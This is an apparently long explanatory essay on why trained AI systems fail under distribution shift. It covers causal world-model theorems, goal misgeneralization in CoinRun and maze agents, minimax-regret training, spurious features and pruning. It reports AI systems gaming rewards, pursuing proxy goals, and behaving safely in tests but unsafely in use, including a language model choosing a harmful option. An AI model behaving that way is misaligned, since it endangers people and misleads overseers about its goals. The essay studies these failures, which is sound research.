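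The cart illustrates the method of the proof. Suppose the person sensor is off, and a person in the area has probability h of standing on the cart's route. An engineer tells the cart that the probability that someone is in the area is q. With the earlier rewards, going is worth 10 − 100·q·h and waiting is worth 8, so the best choice switches from going to waiting when q·h passes 0.02. If the engineer raises q gradually and the cart switches at q = 0.04, h must be 0.5. The proof repeats this step for one variable after another, working backwards from the agent's reward.

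This also works for imperfect agents. If an agent's regret (its shortfall from the best achievable result) is at most δ, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The theorem has several conditions:

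- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the environment.
- At least some shifts change which policy is best.
- The agent copes with local interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it can't observe.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, in which a variable has no effect on the average reward.

The third condition is very demanding. A warehouse manager who worries only about someone unlocking the door doesn't need a cart with a complete causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts requires less causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much less.

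The theorem matters for constant features because an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, as Richens and Everitt point out. Imagine two warehouses with identical records from the months when the guarded area was locked. In one, a barrier separates the area from the cart's route, and going is always fine. In the other, there is no barrier. Any learner that relies only on the records will produce the same cart for both. After the door opens, a cart that waits for people loses 2 points each time in the first warehouse, and a cart that goes loses 98 each time in the second. The difference is a good reason to wait, but it comes from knowing the possible costs and not from the records. (Researchers have studied this kind of caution in Lavaland, a simulated world with a type of terrain that is absent from training.)

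### Objections and extensions

One of two objections in *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* is that real agents have to notice a change through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent is told about it. One of the paper's authors replied persuasively that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must have learned a causal model too. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) later studied agents that are not told which environment they are in, and placed the necessary knowledge in the agent's memory.

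The other objection is that "world model" is a misleading name, because the theorem shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behavior, not that any component inside the agent works like one. This is correct, and it limits what the theorem implies about how agents think. It matters less for safety, because a cart whose choices are inconsistent with the right causal model will fail after some shift, however its software works.

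The theorem assumes that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment, which would exclude most robots. A cart, for example, changes its own position with every move. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their surroundings.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that stays in one environment but has to achieve many different goals. If it succeeds at sequences of up to n subgoals, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent, its policy determines the probability P of every transition to within

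√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This bound is loose for rare events. Suppose the chance that someone steps onto the route during a particular move is one in 10,000. For an agent that can handle 50 subgoals with a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.002, or 20 times the true probability, so an agent that acts as if nobody ever steps out is still well within the bound. The agent would have to handle sequences of about 22,000 subgoals before the bound fell below the true probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents need not learn some low-probability transitions. They also show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one, so a cart that can carry out any delivery in the locked warehouse may still be unprepared for an open door.

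Two later papers relax the assumptions further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, though the model that an observer can extract from a randomized agent is less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals, which is more realistic. But when the agent can observe everything, the guarantee is also only an average over all transitions, so the agent can be completely wrong about the few that involve a person. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A cart whose goals never depend on who is in the guarded area can meet every requirement without learning anything about people.

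## Learning the wrong goal when the telling situations are rare

A cart that has learned nothing about people can still drive well. After someone unlocks the guarded area, it will steer, brake and find its drop-off point as well as before, but now there will be people in its way. Its training record fits both "deliver quickly without endangering anyone" and "deliver quickly", and the cart behaves as if its goal were the second.

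Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations in agents controlled by neural networks. It defines goal misgeneralization as a case where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it appears to pursue a different goal, though it still acts capably. The different goal is a proxy that called for nearly the same behavior as the intended goal during training. The paper contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. A cart that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can do much more damage than one that freezes when the door opens.

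Goal misgeneralization also differs from a faulty reward. If the cart's reward leaves out people, the cart scores well while endangering them. In goal misgeneralization, the reward includes the penalty, so the cart would score badly if anyone computed its reward after the door opened. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that earned reward only for visiting spheres in the correct order, but learned to follow a partner instead. When the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost more and more reward.

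Langosco and colleagues define "appears to pursue a goal" by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, either that it is heading for some goal or that it is following a fixed table of reactions. In a grid world with constructed paths, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered at random when it started from an unfamiliar place. The definition also requires low reward in the new environment but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, doesn't specify how low.

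### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses, comes from a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

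Success rates alone can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

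Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the critic had learned something like "be at the wall" and the actor something like "move right". An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have been wrong.

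A policy that people can read directly is easier to check. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that was controlled by a small decision tree and trained in a grid world where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. The agent's reliance on those fixed positions was visible in the tree before anyone tested it with the objects moved. In that test, the agent got stuck, which is arguably closer to a capability failure than to learning the wrong goal.

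When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that, in a replication, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to generalize to coins anywhere.

Other tasks need more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a progressively larger region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

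### When a wrong goal counts as near-optimal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem on how rare the telling situations can be before ordinary training stops ruling out the proxy goal. The paper divides situations into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing situation, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never discourages the proxy. In a distinguishing situation, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best achievable return on the intended goal by more than some amount C.

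Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training and β their share in use. The danger arises when α is small and β is then large. Returns are scaled between 0 and 1. Let ε be the optimization tolerance, which is how far a policy's average return can fall below the best and still count as near-optimal. Real training always has some tolerance because it stops after a finite time.

Theorem 1 says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that is near-optimal in training, fully optimal for the proxy goal in use, and more than βC short of the best achievable return on the intended goal in use. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. In non-distinguishing situations, this policy loses nothing. In distinguishing ones, it loses at most 1, the whole scale, so its average loss in training is at most

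α · 1 ≤ ε

In use, it loses more than C in a share β of situations, which makes more than βC on average.

For the cart, the proxy goal is to deliver as fast as possible. With the earlier values (10 for going, 8 for waiting and −90 for driving at a person), pursuing it costs nothing when the area is empty and 98 points when somebody is there, or 0.98 on the theorem's scale. If a person is there in one of 10,000 training situations, α is 0.0001 and the average loss is

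98 / 10,000 = 0.0098 points

A careful cart that waited needlessly once in about 200 runs would lose just as much, since each such wait loses 2 points. Any training process that tolerates this small loss also tolerates a cart that drives at every person it meets. Suppose instead that the door opens and a person is there in one of every ten runs. The correct cart then averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8 points, and the proxy cart averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

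If the area was locked throughout training, α is 0 and the theorem applies even with a tolerance of zero, so perfect optimization wouldn't help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases like this, where you can't tell from an agent's behavior in training which of two goals it has.

The theorem shows only that a bad policy can count as near-optimal. The correct policy counts as near-optimal too, and something other than the reward has to decide between them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a simple model of that choice. Training starts from a weighted mixture of fixed policies and shifts weight toward those that earn more. Suppose two policies tie for the best reward r\*, with weights w₁ and w₂, and the mixture currently earns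 r̄ on average. The logarithm of w₁/w₂ then changes at the rate

(w₁ − w₂)(r\* − r̄)

So whichever of the two policies starts ahead increases its lead, as long as some worse policy keeps the average below r\*. In this model, if a new cart starts with a slight bias toward "stop if A" over "stop if A or C", training in the locked warehouse strengthens that bias without any evidence for it.

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so color mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than color.

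### Training against the largest regret

The proxy cart gets away with its mistake because ordinary training averages over situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing the worst case instead. A second program, the adversary, picks the mix of situations in which the current policy has the highest regret, and the agent trains on that mix. The ideal result is a policy that minimizes

max G(π; Λ)

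where G is the expected regret of policy π and the maximum runs over every possible mix of situations Λ. An agent that ignores people has its highest regret in situations with people, so the adversary will keep choosing those until the agent's behavior changes.

By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best achievable return in use, however rare the distinguishing situations were in the original training mix. If the agent can observe which situation it is in, some policy is optimal in every situation. That policy has zero regret, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε under every mix, including the one it meets in use.

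In the cart example, let ε be 0.01 points. If the cart drives at a person with probability p, its regret in that situation is 98p, so p can be at most about one in 10,000. If the same tolerance applied to average reward instead, p could be 1.

This comparison is too favorable to the method, because a worst-case tolerance of 0.01 is much harder to reach than an average one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best under every possible mix must be within ε of the minimum. The theorem is therefore close to a definition of a robust policy. It gives developers a target, but only experiments can show whether training reaches it.

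The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't observe everything. Suppose the cart has to pass a corner of the warehouse that no sensor covers. Going gives 98 points of regret if a person is there, and waiting gives 2 if nobody is. Going with a probability of 2% minimizes the worst case, with an expected regret of 1.96 either way. Since no policy can guarantee less regret at that corner, the objective doesn't reward reducing regret below 1.96 anywhere else. A policy that drives at a detected person 2% of the time could still be a perfect minimax-regret policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refined version of the objective can address this.

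### Mice, cheese and keys

They tested the idea in mazes on a 13-by-13 grid, where a simulated mouse has to find cheese or open chests. The baseline was domain randomization, the standard method, which draws training mazes from a fixed mix. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in that mix from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried 0 and 100%. The last column gives the approximate share at which domain randomization led to the intended goal:

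| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing mazes | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys too | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

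Below these shares, the mice were still capable. In the first two tasks, for example, they did well in ordinary mazes and went to the corner or the dish in the distinguishing ones.

They compared this with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay keeps a collection of 4,096 mazes in which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the mazes in its collection and keeps the edited versions with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls but not the cheese, so they could produce a distinguishing maze only from another distinguishing maze.

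Both methods need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible return in a maze. The practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved there so far. The researchers also tried an ideal version that computes the true maximum.

The regret-based methods usually found the rare mazes and trained on them far more often than they would appear by chance. In Cheese in the Corner, when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, agents trained with any of these methods learned the intended goal, while agents trained with domain randomization did not. With ACCEL and the ideal estimate, agents learned the intended goal in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one in 100,000. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train as domain randomization. With more training time in Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually recovered at a share of one in 1,000,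 but at lower shares it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The input format mattered too. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent received the position of the dish six times and the position of the cheese once. With a single copy of the dish's position, even domain randomization was fairly robust. Extra copies made it much less robust, but they affected the regret-based methods much less. Duplicating an input can therefore change which goal an agent learns, even though it adds no information.

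### Where regret-based training failed

Agents trained with any method weaker than ACCEL with the ideal estimate still learned the proxy when the share of distinguishing mazes was low enough. If the original mix contained no distinguishing mazes, the adversary had none to find, but ACCEL succeeded even then when the researchers let its edits move the cheese freely. Some trained agents also failed at individual cheese positions although they succeeded at most others.

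In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. With few chests, the agent rarely earned a high return by luck, so its best return so far understated what was possible, and the estimate understated its regret. The same thing could happen to the cart. If it has kept driving every time a person was there, its best and latest returns in that situation are both −90. Its estimated regret is therefore zero, and the adversary turns to other situations. The estimate starts to work only after the cart has waited for someone at least once.

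Training on the situations with the lowest reward avoids this estimate, but it can fill training with situations that no policy can solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in Cheese in the Corner, mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese made up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixes, compared with 18% of ordinary mazes. The agents didn't learn to handle even ordinary mazes well. Unsolvable mazes have zero regret, since no policy could do better, so an adversary that selects mazes for high regret doesn't favor them.

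### Can the trainer build the situation, and is the reward right in it?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that anyone knows the proxy goal in advance, so nobody has to suspect the person sensor in particular. This is an advantage over giving extra weight to rare cases. But they do assume that the trainer can generate distinguishing situations. Their maze generator had a setting for the position of the cheese. A warehouse simulator needs a setting for people, and somebody has to decide to include it. In other fields, such situations may be impossible to create. A hospital, for example, can't send random pneumonia patients home to find out which ones die. When training can't cover these situations, the agent needs another safeguard, such as asking an expert.

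The second assumption is that the reward is right in the rare situations, and regret-based training can do harm if it isn't. Suppose the cart's reward covers deliveries and waiting but not people. A cart that waits for people then loses 2 points each time, which counts as regret. The adversary will select situations with people, and the cart will learn to stop waiting. Ordinary training would also teach it to stop, but much more slowly if people are rare.

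Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. Rewards learned from human feedback are an obvious concern. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that played the game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level, but it was rewarded for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely. Measured by that reward, an agent that went on to finish the level would have high regret.

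Armstrong and colleagues tested their company's method, ACE, which is meant to work without a reward in the new situations. ACE collected images from 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved, and used them to produce two hypotheses about what earned the reward: getting the coin or reaching the right end of the level. A person then picked the correct hypothesis from two pictures. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. An agent that pursued the average of both hypotheses, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

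This is a promising way to use a small amount of human judgment, although 71.70% is still far from reliable and the algorithm is proprietary. The algorithm also needs some examples of the new situation. The locked warehouse would provide no images of people, so the algorithm could not form the second hypothesis.

### The same failure in language models

Goal misgeneralization doesn't require reinforcement learning. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post that accompanied the 2022 paper, describes how Gopher, an early language model, learned a task from a few examples in its prompt and then asked the user redundant questions. Newer experiments reproduce the CoinRun failure quite directly in language models.

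Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice math problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but "solve the problem" and "choose A" earned the same reward, so α was zero. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right. After training on shuffled answers, the same model got 82% right.

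Many of the models could still do the math. A judge model classified about 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test problems as cases where the written reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave 19%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A monitor that scores reasoning one step at a time could miss this failure. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the evidence for step-by-step scoring, which comes mainly from math, doesn't show that it can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

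The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, but the eight-billion-parameter Llama model did not, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The most susceptible model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also showed the habit on an ethical question. When asked to choose between a harmful option and honest work, it chose harm in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but it shows how a preference for a position can override content that matters for safety.

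A cue can replace a safety-critical feature more directly. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, researchers gave models harmful and harmless prompts in different writing styles. The models learned to rely on style rather than safety principles, and behaved safely in tests but unsafely in realistic use. Here, harmfulness corresponds to C, and style to a feature that duplicated it in training.

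Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built a more extreme case. They first trained a small model to answer as one of two characters, each of which answered questions under one label and refused them under another. Further training on questions with the first label raised accuracy on those questions from 40% to 63%, but accuracy under the second label fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were identical. Because the researchers planted both characters, the experiment shows that training can have this effect but not how often it happens naturally.

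Language-model agents can also carry over goals from earlier training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent in a grid world always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. But keys also influenced the agent when there was nothing to unlock, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games.

This kind of persistence may make it harder to repair a system by adding the missing situations later. Brown and Young trained some of their maze agents on one goal and then on another, and found that features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents also learned much less about the new feature. A cart that already stops for blocked paths may therefore learn little about people from later examples in which people block the path.

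Mishra and colleagues tried such a repair by training their models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Some models recovered on the math problems, but on 50 questions from other subjects, two of the three trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time.

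## Evidence that ignoring features makes systems more reliable

The language models that kept choosing option A relied on the position of the answer, a spurious feature that reliably predicted the correct answer only in training. A system that receives every available input can pick up more spurious features, which is a good reason to discard some inputs.

### When extra information makes a driver worse

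In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a problem with this approach using two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well but is useless on the road, because there the light comes on only if the network has already braked. The second network's images leave out the dashboard, so it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

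When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in several simulated tasks, the resulting policies needed many more demonstrations to match policies trained without it, or never matched them. They also cite a driving experiment in a realistic video game that compared two networks, only one of which received the car's recent path. That network predicted recorded driving better, but it covered only about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions. A developer who chose between them by their scores on held-out recordings would therefore have picked the worse driver.

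This is still a problem for robots. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small network to correct it, using examples in which a human operator took over. The target for the small network is

correction = operator's action − model's action

If the small network receives the large model's action as an input, it can copy that action with a minus sign. This cancels the large model's contribution, so the small network has to learn the operator's whole action from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction this way is equivalent to learning the whole action, however much data there is. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time by itself, 95% with corrections from a network that didn't receive its action, and 40% with corrections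 from a network that did.

### Why learners use features they don't need

A learner might use a spurious feature because the true one is incomplete or hard to learn. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why this also happens when the true feature is sufficient. Their standard example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. The animal's shape is always enough to tell them apart, but most of the cows in training stand on grass and most of the camels on sand.

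They found two causes. The first, geometric skew, concerns a linear classifier that uses the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side with a score of at least 1. In the image datasets they examined, fitting more examples took larger weights. The classifier can therefore save weight by using the background for the typical animals and making the shape weights just large enough for the exceptions, such as cows on sand. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the background is coded as −1 or 1, its weight w satisfies

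1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the background's weight w is at least 0.6. Changing the background then moves the score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an animal that had a score of 1. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the background gets no weight.

The second cause, statistical skew, comes from gradient descent. Early in training, all examples have about equal influence. If the background matches the animal in a share p of them, the first updates push its weight in proportion to

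p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Later updates can undo this, but they shrink as the classifier improves. The background's influence relative to the shape's falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time in steps. Relative influence at step 1,000 would therefore take until roughly step 1,000,000 to halve.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which every image appeared once with a matching spurious feature and once with a mismatched one. They then copied the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new information, but networks trained on the larger dataset relied more on the spurious feature. This is another reason to be careful about copying the cart's "stop" examples to balance its data, because copying also strengthens the link between "stop" and any accidental feature those examples share.

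Later theory supports this account. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the same factor, 2p − 1, for how fast part of a simple network learns a spurious feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network on a task where the true rule combines two inputs but a single spurious input usually gives the right answer. The spurious feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it. This is more worrying because some repairs assume that the network has learned both features and only needs to weight them differently.

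### Games that became easier

If a policy depends on an accidental feature, it may fail even when its task gets easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this with modified Atari games. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle to estimate where the ball is. In one variation, the opponent stands still while the ball moves toward the agent. This makes the game no harder, but agents that relied on the opponent's paddle did much worse.

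More than 120 volunteers each practiced one of 15 games and then played a variation of it. Their average scores rose in 13 of the games, but the agents' scores fell sharply in most of the games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its performance in ten games.

These results don't all show reliance on a spurious feature. In a variation of Freeway, a game where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. An agent may fail there because the scene is unlike any in its training. The Pong result is better evidence, because each image still looks like ordinary Pong and only the relation between the ball and the opponent has changed. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the agent would not have revealed the problem, since they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

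### Letting the learner choose what to ignore

The obvious remedy is to have the learner find the irrelevant inputs and turn them down. Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, do this by multiplying each input xᵢ by a learned number between 0 and 1:

masked input = σ(θᵢ) · xᵢ, where σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Every θᵢ starts at 0, so every input starts at half strength. The mask is the same in all states. The algorithm adjusts it during ordinary training, with no separate objective for finding irrelevant inputs.

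The experiments tested the mask on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and swimming, with three reinforcement learning algorithms. Each task had 40 added distractor variables. Half were random noise, and the other half depended on the agent's actions but had no effect on the task. For comparison, an "oracle" agent received only the relevant variables. Agents that received all the variables without a mask did consistently worse than the oracle, while the mask brought average performance close to the oracle's.

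In an easy reaching task, nearly all the mask values ended up close to 0 or 1. In a harder swimming task they stayed in between, though the relevant variables still had higher values than the irrelevant ones. Senapati and Hanna also prove that, in a simple regression problem, a distractor slows learning even with unlimited data, because it can temporarily stand in for a constant in the formula.

The study is strong evidence that ignoring irrelevant inputs helps while they stay irrelevant. Two of the algorithms were tested with newly drawn distractors of the same kind as in training, and the third was scored on its training runs. No distractor affected the reward or the relevant variables, so the study doesn't show what happens when a masked variable starts to matter.

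Suppose people often walked through the guarded area during the cart's training, but a barrier separated them from its route. C varied but going was always right, so a mask should turn C down. If someone removes the barrier, the cart will drive at people. More training could raise the mask again, but slowly. With plain gradient descent, each update to θ includes the factor σ(θ) · (1 − σ(θ)), which is 0.25 at the start and about 0.001 once the mask has fallen to 0.001, so relearning would start with updates at least 250 times smaller.

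If the area was locked instead, the mask value of C would stay at its starting value of 0.5, just as the weight on C stayed at its starting value in the linear model. A value near 0 would be evidence that the training data had tested the input, while a value of 0.5 might mean that they never did. But the swimming task shows that a difficult task can also produce intermediate values.

### Showing the agent only its surroundings

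People can also decide in advance what an agent should see. In *CROP*, Altmann, Ritz and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross a small grid without stepping into holes. Agents earned 50 points for reaching the goal, lost 1 for each step, and lost 50 for stepping into a hole, which ended the attempt. The researchers used a single layout for all the training, then moved the holes.

Agents that saw the whole grid learned to avoid the holes in training, but in the new layout they went straight into the nearest one. Other agents saw only the area within two cells of them, the four neighboring cells, or the distances to the nearest objects of each type. With any of these reduced views, agents took the shortest safe path in the new layout.

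Besides removing information, the reduced views described the input in a way that made a constant feature vary. In the full view, "there is a hole in row 3, column 4" never changed during training, so the agent could succeed by memorizing a route. In a view centered on the agent, "there is a hole to my right" changed as the agent moved, so it could learn that moving right was a mistake when a hole was there.

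The view also suited the task, because a hole harms only an agent that steps into it. A cart that needs three cells to stop would have to see further than two. In a harder test, agents trained in one larger maze and then faced 100 others. Agents using the view based on object distances showed signs of overfitting, as did those using the full view. Removing inputs doesn't help if the remaining ones still let the agent memorize its training layout.

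### One mask, two opposite results

The clearest evidence of the trade-off comes from an experiment in which the same masks helped after one change and hurt after another. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained Atari agents on images that showed only the objects and left out the background. One of the games was Riverraid, in which the player flies a jet along a river and has to avoid the banks. All four versions of the mask hid the river. This table compares agents that used them with an agent that saw the full image:

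| Version of the game | Score with the full image | Scores with the four masks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,849 | 7,939 to 8,160 |
| New colors | 392 | 7,674 to 8,179 |
| Straight river | 6,689 | 2,705 to 2,932 |

In the original game, hiding the river did not hurt the agents' performance, apparently because they could learn its course by playing. When the colors changed, the agent with the full image failed almost completely, while the masked agents performed almost as well as before. When the river changed shape, the masked agents lost nearly two thirds of their score, and the agent with the full image lost about 15%.

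Dropping a feature makes a system more reliable if the feature later changes in a way that shouldn't affect the system's behavior, but less reliable if the change should affect it. We can't tell from the original scores which agent will do better, because that depends on what changes next.

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements, and they often rely on the camera angle or the background. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that a training method designed to reduce this reliance often eliminated it and made the models more robust. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, used a different method with the same aim and reached an average success rate of 69.1% on a test with visual changes, 11.4 percentage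 points above the best alternative. Both methods treat these details as irrelevant. That is reasonable for picking up a bowl, but the background can include a person standing behind the bowl, whose presence matters for safety.

### Why the training data can't decide

Recordings from two cars might each show a dashboard light that is on exactly when the driver is braking. In the first car, the brake pedal switches on the light. In the second, the light comes on when a radar detects an obstacle, and the driver brakes in response. If the recordings store one image per second and all come from clear days, they can be identical. A network for the first car should ignore the light, but one for the second should brake when it comes on, because in fog the light may be the only sign of an obstacle. As with the two warehouses that had identical records, no algorithm that learns only from the recordings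 can make the right choice for both cars.

Someone could settle the question by switching the light on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues use this idea. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about selected situations or by running the candidate policies and comparing their rewards. In two simple control tasks, running the policies identified the true causes within tens of attempts. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead relies on being able to set the system's starting state. It proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never masks an input that influences the expert.

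Experiments of this kind are harder when the feature is safety-critical. Measuring how much reward a policy loses by ignoring C means letting a cart drive at people, unless a simulator can replace the warehouse. De Haan and colleagues note that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations where a learner would need the driver's input.

Keeping every input by default can also be unsafe, since the network that kept the dashboard light is the one that fails to brake for a pedestrian. Keeping C is cautious only because someone knows what the sensor measures and that a person in the area can only be a reason to stop.

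## What compressed networks and shortened contexts lose

A system that has learned to respond to people can lose that response after training. Large networks need a lot of computing resources, so engineers often shrink them before installing them in a robot or a phone. Some software also shortens a running model's input to save time and memory. Both methods usually score parts of the network or input by importance and remove the lowest-scoring ones. As with the pruning of trees and rules, a part that matters in only a few cases can easily get a low score.

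### Removing the smallest weights

Magnitude pruning ranks a network's weights by absolute value and sets the smallest ones to zero. The share of weights set to zero is called the sparsity.

A weight's size is only a rough guide to its effect. Suppose the cart's person sensor reports a number from 0 to 100 instead of yes or no, and its weight is 0.01. A clear detection adds 1 to the total, which is enough to stop the cart, but magnitude pruning would treat this weight as one of the least important. WANDA, a newer method for language models, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input in a small data sample. This accounts for the sensor's larger scale, but if the guarded area was empty throughout the sample, the sensor's input was always 0, so its weight scores 0 however large it is.

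Average accuracy would hardly reveal the loss, because ignoring C cost only 0.03 percentage points in the earlier log of 10,000 situations.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such hidden losses in image classifiers. They trained 30 networks at each of four sparsity levels and compared them with unpruned networks. These are the results for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes of objects:

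| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Test images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

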